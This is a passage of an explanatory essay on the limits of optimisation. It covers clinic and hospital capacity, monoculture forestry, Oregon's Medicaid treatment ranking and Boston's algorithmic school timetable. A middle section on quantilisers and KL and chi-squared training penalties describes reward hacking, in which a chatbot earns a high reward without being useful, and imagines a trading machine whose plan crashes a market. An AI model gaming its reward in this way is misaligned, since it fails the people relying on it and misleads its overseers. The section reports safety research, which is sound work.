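Raising the doctor's utilisation from 90% to 95% lets the doctor see about 6% more patients but doubles the time patients spend in the clinic. A manager who counted only the cost of the doctor and the room would keep raising utilisation towards 100%. If the manager also counts patients' time, the best level is 80%, and it would fall to 67% if their time were worth £40 an hour.

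Real services can often run closer to full capacity than this. If ten doctors shared one queue and were each busy 90% of the time, the average patient would spend about 1 hour 40 minutes in the clinic instead of 10 hours, because one long consultation would no longer hold everyone up. Appointments and more predictable consultation lengths also help. The model also leaves out patients who give up and go home, and nurses who move urgent cases to the front.

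Hospital beds seem to follow the same pattern. In 1999 Adrian Bagust, Michael Place and John Posnett simulated an acute hospital and found that it began to risk running out of beds when average occupancy exceeded about 85%, and could expect regular shortages at 90% or more. Managers often quote 85% as a safe limit, but the figure came from a simulation, and a large hospital should be able to run fuller than a small one. A Danish study published in 2014 found death rates about 9% higher when bed occupancy was high than when it was low. Some of the difference could be because full hospitals admit only sicker patients.

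### German forests and robustness

In the clinic, managers can at least see the spare capacity before they cut it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described German foresters who removed a protection they hadn't recognised.

From the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady supply of timber and revenue. Foresters measured the wood in a standard tree, cleared the undergrowth and replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of trees of the same age, often Norway spruce. The first planting did very well in soil that the old woodland had enriched over centuries, and inexperienced labourers could manage the rows. Villagers lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the timber accounts.

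The second planting often did badly. The uniform stands returned little to the soil and suffered more from pests and storms. Scott quotes an estimate that planting only spruce eventually reduced production by 20% to 30%. Since a spruce takes about 80 years to mature, a forester could have checked his yields throughout his career and found nothing wrong.

In *The Optimization Trap*, Hagens summarises an interview with the biologist Olivier Hamant, who makes a general case against this kind of efficiency. Hamant distinguishes performance (reaching a goal with few resources) from robustness (the ability to stay stable and viable when conditions fluctuate). He argues that nature rarely selects the most efficient organism, and that living things rely on diversity, redundancy and cooperation to survive shocks.

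A defender of optimisation can answer that natural selection favours survival and reproduction, so robust organisms are the ones that did well on that objective. A forester can likewise include storms in the objective. Suppose a spruce plantation yields 100 in a good period and 20 in a bad one, while a mixed forest yields 80 and 70. If p is the chance of a bad period, spruce yields 100 − 80p on average and the mixed forest 80 − 10p. The mixed forest is better whenever p is above about 29%.

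This answer is correct, but it requires the forester to know the risks. The early foresters had no figure for p, because nobody had yet grown a second crop. One alternative is the max-min rule, which needs no probabilities. Under this rule, the forester chooses the option with the best worst case, which is the mixed forest. The rule can be far too cautious, since the forester would reject spruce even if bad periods came once in ten thousand years. It also protects only against dangers that somebody has listed.

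Diversity among a system's parts offers some protection if the parts fail for different reasons. Edward Tenner, a historian of technology, told Knowledge at Wharton that aircraft designers use several control systems with different hardware and with software written by different people. If each of three systems fails on one flight in a thousand and the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. But if the systems share a fault, having three may be no safer than having one.

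### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimisation without having to list every danger. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a machine told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative to a maximiser is a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted set of options.

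Suppose careful human traders have supplied 10,000 plans, one of which would crash the market. A plan chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the crash. If the disastrous plan scores highest, a maximiser will choose it. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it has only a 1 in 100 chance of choosing that plan.

The general bound follows in two steps. Let g(a) be the chance of picking option a at random from the trusted set, and c(a) the harm it would do, which can't be negative. Keeping only the top fraction q makes each surviving option at most 1/q times as likely as before, so its chance is no more than g(a)/q. Adding up chance times harm over all the options then gives:

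expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ g(a)c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted set. With q = 0.01 and a base harm of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plan is dangerous or why.

Choosing plans this way lowers the average score. *Explained Simply*, an introduction on the website LessWrong, points out that people can choose q according to how much risk they will accept. Repetition also weakens the protection, since a machine that picked a plan this way 100 times could cause one crash on average. The bound also relies on a plan doing no more harm when a machine carries it out than it would have done in the trusted set. This may not hold if thousands of machines follow similar plans at once.

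Developers often set a related limit when they train chatbots, penalising the chatbot for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty may not help if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. A chatbot can then receive a very high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

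This is possible because the penalty depends on an average. Suppose the original model would give a bizarre answer once in a billion times, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The answer is now a million times more likely, but the divergence is only about 0.013. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6, yet it can't make any answer more than 100 times more likely.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which penalises such jumps much more severely and is about 1,000 in the same example. In 2025 they reported that a version of it prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in four settings, including chatbot training. Reward hacking happens when a system raises its score without doing what people want. A developer still needs an original model that behaves acceptably, because both penalties only keep the new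 model close to the original.

### When to push and when to stop

It makes sense to optimise hard when people can check the winning option against the real aim before acting on it, when a mistake would be easy to undo, and when the improvement doesn't use up capacity that somebody will need when things go wrong. Kidney donor matching meets these conditions fairly well. A computer can compare a huge number of combinations at almost no cost, and doctors test each match before they operate.

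Elsewhere, an official should stop optimising when the next gain is smaller than what everyone affected loses by it, or too small to distinguish from error in the score. In the one-doctor clinic, going from 80% to 90% use saves £22 per patient on the doctor and the room but takes up £50 worth of the patient's time, so 80% is far enough. If a mistake would be hard to reverse, she should stay close to what people have already tried, however good the forecast looks. A forester who favours spruce can plant it on one hillside and leave the rest of the woodland alone until the second crop has grown.

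## Two public decisions assessed: Oregon's treatment list and Boston's school timetable

Oregon once used a formula to rank the medical treatments it might pay for, and Boston used an algorithm to choose start times for its schools. Both governments consulted the public before doing the calculations, and both withdrew the first result soon after people saw it.

### Ranking treatments in Oregon

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, to spend the money on basic care for more people. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died while his family was trying to raise money for a bone-marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, a doctor and president of the state senate, thought the state should ration care openly. Under his plan, Medicaid would cover everyone below the poverty line, but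 only for treatments that ranked high enough on a public list. A commission would rank the treatments, and legislators would decide how far down the list to fund but couldn't change the order.

The commission used a form of the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) to compare treatments as different as dental work and appendix surgery. A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year in poorer health counts as a number in between. If a hip replacement raises a patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for 15 years, she gains 0.2 × 15 = 3 QALYs. If the operation costs £9,000, each QALY costs £3,000.

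Panels of doctors estimated how well each treatment worked, and about 1,000 Oregonians rated symptoms and disabilities in a telephone survey. In May 1990 the commission released a draft that ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, with the cheapest QALYs first. The physician David Hadorn drew attention to four of them the following year:

| Treatment | Gain in quality of life | Years it lasts | Cost | Cost per QALY | Rank |
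|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental cap for exposed pulp | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | $117.60 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $117.80 | 372 |
| Splint for a jaw disorder | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | $122.20 | 376 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $122.50 | 377 |

(Because of rounding, dividing the figures shown gives slightly different costs per QALY.)

The list ranked dental caps just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a potentially fatal condition in which the embryo grows outside the womb. One commissioner, Harvey Klevit, said he read two pages and threw the list away.

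One operation costs as much as 105 caps, and either option gains about 34 QALYs, which helps explain the ranking. People who were shocked by the list were probably comparing one life with a single cap rather than with the 105 that the formula implies. The ranking is another case of the problem of adding up many small benefits.

### Bad data or a bad method?

David Eddy, another American physician, asked in 1991 whether cost-effectiveness analysis had failed in Oregon, and put much of the blame on how the state had carried it out. The commission had grouped together patients who would benefit by very different amounts, and many of its cost figures were unreliable. The ranking was close enough for such errors to change it. If a cap actually cost $76, its cost per QALY would double and it would fall far below the surgery.

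Hadorn thought that better data wouldn't have fixed the list. Most people feel a duty to rescue someone whose life is in danger, which ethicists call the rule of rescue, and cost per QALY doesn't account for it.

Bad data can explain why a particular treatment was misplaced, but the method could rank the cap above the surgery even with perfect data. The surgery gains about 106 times as many QALYs, so the cap would rank higher if it cost less than 1/106 as much. Among 1,600 treatments, some minor ones are bound to be that cheap. Hadorn was therefore right that the method itself would produce such results. They would have done less harm than people feared, though, because the order matters only near the point where the money runs out. Both treatments were in the top quarter of the list, so the state would probably have paid for both.

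The commission responded by sorting the treatments into 17 categories and ranking the categories first, taking into account what people had said at 47 public meetings. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery ranked highest, followed by maternity care and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life ranked lowest. The commissioners then ordered the treatments within each category and moved some by hand when the result seemed unreasonable.

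These adjustments made the list less scientific, but they weren't necessarily a mistake. The categories also helped the commission with later decisions, because it could place a new treatment in a category before anyone had an opinion about its rank. The meetings were a weaker basis for claiming public support, because most of the roughly 1,000 people who attended worked in health care and few were on Medicaid.

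### The disability objection

Oregon needed federal approval, and in August 1992 the administration of George H. W. Bush refused it. Officials objected that the survey ratings treated life with a disability as worth less, and that the plan would therefore violate the Americans with Disabilities Act.

Suppose an operation would give either of two people 20 more years of life, and the scale rates life in a wheelchair at 0.7. Saving the person who can walk gains 20 QALYs, but saving the wheelchair user gains only 14, although she may value her life just as much. People with disabilities also tend to rate their own quality of life higher than outsiders rate it.

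Oregon's list placed treatments that save a life but leave a disability below those that lead to full recovery. It did this even though, as Oregon could point out, it ranked treatments and not patients, so appendicitis had the same rank whoever had it.

If the weights are removed altogether, a year in a wheelchair counts the same as a year in full health, so preventing paralysis counts as no benefit. One compromise is to count every year of life a treatment adds as a full year, and use the weights only when a treatment improves someone's health. But then a treatment that saves people and leaves them in constant pain scores as well as one that leaves them healthy.

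Oregon dropped the survey ratings and ranked treatments mainly by how likely they were to prevent death, again adjusting the order by hand. The new list took effect in February 1994, and the programme paid for the first 565 of its 696 treatments. The list led to little rationing in practice. Jonathan Oberlander and two colleagues reported in 2001 that it had saved only about 2% of the programme's costs over five years, while the wider plan had extended insurance to about 100,000 more people.

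### The end of the list

Oregon still uses the list. Federal rules generally forbid a state to refuse a required Medicaid service just because of the patient's diagnosis, so Oregon has needed a waiver to use it. In *Prioritized List of Health Services Moves from Waiver to State Plan Authority* (2022), the Oregon Health Authority said the process had proved itself and would no longer need a waiver. Officials later announced that they would phase the list out.

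The waiver ends on January 1, 2027. According to the Oregon Health Authority, the federal Medicaid agency confirmed in January 2026 that the state may no longer deny coverage because of a treatment's rank. Oregon will instead group services into federal categories and decide which to cover. Some members of the state's work group on the change did not accept that the list had to be dropped. *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025), from COHO, an association of health plans, includes complaints that officials had "failed to do basic due diligence" on the effects.

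Kitzhaber intended the list to make legislators show the public what a budget cut would remove. But the line between funded and unfunded treatments hasn't moved since 2012, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update*, so legislators haven't used the list that way for over a decade.

### Boston's buses and bells

A school bus in Boston can serve up to three schools each morning if they start at different times, so the timetable affects how many buses the city needs and when children get up. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the algorithms they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to plan the city's bus service and school start times.

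The designers first used the algorithm to find routes that needed as few buses as possible, within limits on how far children walked, how long they rode and how many seats and wheelchair spaces each bus had. They also had buses arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school began, so that a traffic jam wouldn't make every later trip late. They found that 530 buses could do the work of 650, but the district removed only 50 in the first year. This saved about $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

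The start times were harder. The district had begun asking people about their values in 2016, and from the answers it drew four main goals:

- More high school students should start after 8:00, because teenagers need to sleep later.
- Fewer elementary school children should finish after 4:00, when it may soon be dark.
- Schools with many special-needs pupils should get priority.
- Money saved on buses should go to classrooms.

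The district also wanted to achieve all this fairly. To turn the goals into an objective, the designers gave each school S a cost c(S, t) for starting at time t, which was higher when that time conflicted with a goal. They gave each pair of schools S and S′ a second cost, which was higher when one bus couldn't easily serve both. The algorithm looked for the timetable with the lowest value of:

Σ c(S, t) + Σ c(S, t, S′, t′)

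The first sum covers the schools and the second covers the pairs. Officials chose how much weight each goal received.

Nobody can compare every possible timetable, because there are about 10¹²⁰ of them. The algorithm picks a few schools at random, finds their best times while the others stay fixed, and repeats this until nothing improves. A better timetable may still exist if reaching it would require moving several schools at once. The paper labels the district's chosen plan "Optimal", but it is only the best plan the search found for a particular set of weights.

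The plan did very well against its own goals. It would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that up to $18 million would go back into classrooms. The Boston School Committee unanimously approved the policy in December 2017.

### The protest

The district published the new times that month, and families learned that 84% of schools would change times. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, describes what followed. Some elementary schools would go from a 9:30 start to 7:15. Parents with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules, and others would have to pay for more after-school care. More than 8,000 people signed a petition,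 and about 80 people testified against the plan. The district withdrew it on December 22, about two weeks after the vote.

The designers argue that the old timetable was worse, especially for poorer families. Bertsimas and colleagues found that elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. White students were also the most likely to have the popular start times between 8:00 and 9:00, although only 39% did. Under the new plan, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started at those times.

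Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had signed a newspaper article criticising the city's process. He partly changed his mind after the designers showed him a photograph of the protesters. Ito (2018) recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that nearly all the protesters were white, in a school system where about 15% of families were white. He came to think that most people would have preferred the new timetable if they had understood its purpose.

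This is hard to reconcile with the district's own survey, which found broad disagreement even within single schools. More explanation wouldn't have given everyone a time they liked. Best Practice AI, drawing on the *Boston Globe*, compares two plans. One, similar to the chosen plan, satisfied 40% of parents and needed 480 buses, while the other satisfied 56% but needed 935. The first saved at least $12 million and the second cost at least $33.5 million, so each extra percentage point of satisfied parents would have cost about $2.8 million.

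Not all the critics were defending a privilege. Goodman reports that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less flexibility to rearrange their lives. A parent on an hourly wage may lose a job over a change that an office worker can absorb. The plan shared out good start times equally, but that didn't ensure that the burden of changing to them was equal. The Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* also criticises the district for relying on an algorithm without being open about it or showing families enough respect.

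The algorithm may not have been what most upset the protesters who carried signs saying "Families over algorithms". In a national survey experiment about allocating scarce tutoring, Johnson and Zhang (2025) found that American parents thought algorithms fairer than lotteries, administrative rules or professional judgement. But tutoring is a benefit, and parents may feel differently about an algorithm that takes something away.

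Boston's objective could have included much of what it left out. The designers could have raised c(S, t) when t was far from the school's existing time, and added a penalty for pairs of schools that shared many families but started at very different times. Goodman suggests that putting more weight on stability might have won more support, though with some loss of equity. To that extent, Boston maximised the wrong thing. But a better timetable wouldn't have answered the complaint about respect if families still had no real say.

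### A second attempt in San Francisco

Two designers of Boston's timetable, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked on school start times in San Francisco with Zhen Lian. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, they looked for timetables that were "good enough" instead of the best. A simpler estimate of bus costs let them produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. Officials could tick constraints in a spreadsheet, look at the results and change their minds.

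San Francisco adopted new start times for all 133 schools in 2021. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* puts the savings at more than $5 million a year. The student poster *Surprise?* (2023) reports that, a year after the change, families rated it 3.26 out of 5 on average, where 3 is neutral, but African American families rated it 2.98.

The comparison with Boston doesn't isolate the effect of the method. A new state law required later starts, and the schools were teaching online because of the pandemic, so families had already lost their routines. Officials rather than parents explored the options, and a parent who objected in Boston might have objected to that too.

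### Setting an objective in public

A public body should publish its objective before optimising, including the weights and a list of what it has left out. Boston's goals were easy to support, but a parent couldn't tell from them that her four-year-old might have to be at school by 7:15. If the district had announced that the plan gave no weight to how much a school's start time changed, she would have known to ask about it.

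Elected politicians should choose the weights, because voters can vote them out. Bostonians had agreed on broad goals but not on how much of a small child's sleep to give up for a teenager's, and an algorithm can't settle that for them. So Boston lacked the agreed standard that Bertsimas and colleagues hope algorithms will apply to free decisions from "the political whims of special interest groups".

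Officials should consult people before the search, while officials have no plan of their own to defend, and again afterwards. Boston's consultation reached about 10,000 people and included 17 public meetings, but families hadn't seen how the changes would affect them. *Optimization Meets Participation* describes the same problem in drawing school zones, where officials ask people for their preferences before showing them any feasible map. Boston's schools with more disadvantaged students also had lower response rates to the survey, so a plan that followed the answers would have favoured better-off families.

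In the second round, people should see several plans that score nearly as well as the best. Suppose one timetable needs 480 buses and changes start times at 84% of schools, while another needs 484 and changes them at 60%. The estimates are probably not accurate enough to show which plan costs less, but families would care a great deal about how many schools have to change. Officials who see only the top-scoring plan won't know that four more buses could spare about a quarter of the schools a change.

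A pilot can reveal problems that nobody mentioned in a meeting. Boston introduced its new bus routes cautiously, removing 50 buses when, according to the model, it could have removed 120, and it kept those routes after abandoning the timetable. Start times are harder to pilot because schools share buses, but a district could change one group of schools at a time.

People also need a way to appeal. Goodman points out that Boston offered families none, and suggests a tool that would show how changing one school's time would affect the others. But the families most likely to appeal are often those with the most time and the best connections, and Bertsimas and colleagues warn that piecemeal changes tend to benefit the most vocal schools. An appeals panel should therefore publish its grounds for granting exceptions and say who each one disadvantages.

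Finally, the decision needs a review date and someone who must act on it. Boston's 1990 policy required groups of schools to rotate through the start times every five years, which would have shared the bad times among them. The city never enforced it, and most schools still had their 1990 times in 2017.

### Letting people build the formula

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) went beyond consultation in the WeBuildAI project, working with a food charity that had to decide which organisation should receive each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of organisations. For every donation, the models ranked the possible organisations and the algorithm counted the rankings as votes.

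Lee and her colleagues reported that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that both the procedure and the distribution of food became fairer. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm closer to local values. It also warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing, and that participation is much more complex at the national level. A food charity can get most of the people it deals with into a few workshops, which a health service can't do. Somebody also has to decide who gets a vote and how much each vote counts.

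Asking people what they want doesn't guarantee a fair result either. San Francisco used to assign pupils to schools partly using families' ranked choices. The district found that families had trouble using the system and that segregation had increased since it began, and voted in 2018 to replace it. People may also refuse to take part because they object to the whole scheme. *Power to the People?* (2022) treats abstaining as a possible form of participation, so organisers shouldn't take silence as agreement.

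### Acemoglu's reply to the Pope

A school district can hold a vote on its timetable, but the public has much less control over what a private company builds. In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV called for open debate about the values in AI. The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu welcomed the letter but thought it didn't go far enough.

Acemoglu (2026) argues in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* that the AI industry has chosen the wrong aim. It tries to make machines that do whatever people can do, when it could build machines that help people do more, such as tools that help electricians find faults or nurses interpret symptoms. He doubts the usual reply that automation can benefit everyone if governments redistribute the gains. Four decades of digital automation have concentrated the gains at the top, he argues, and he sees little reason to expect a different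 result from more powerful machines in fewer hands.

Acemoglu therefore wants to move from urging change to making policy. He calls for antitrust action against the dominant platforms, public investment in AI that complements human work, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for workers and citizens over the data these systems use.

The pope's argument about design depends partly on the claim that machine and human intelligence are fundamentally different, which many AI researchers would dispute. If machines become good at nearly everything people do, it will be harder to find work in which machines only assist. But the case for policy doesn't depend on that claim, because a company that earns more by replacing nurses than by helping them has little reason to change its aim when a pope asks it to, even in a persuasive letter.
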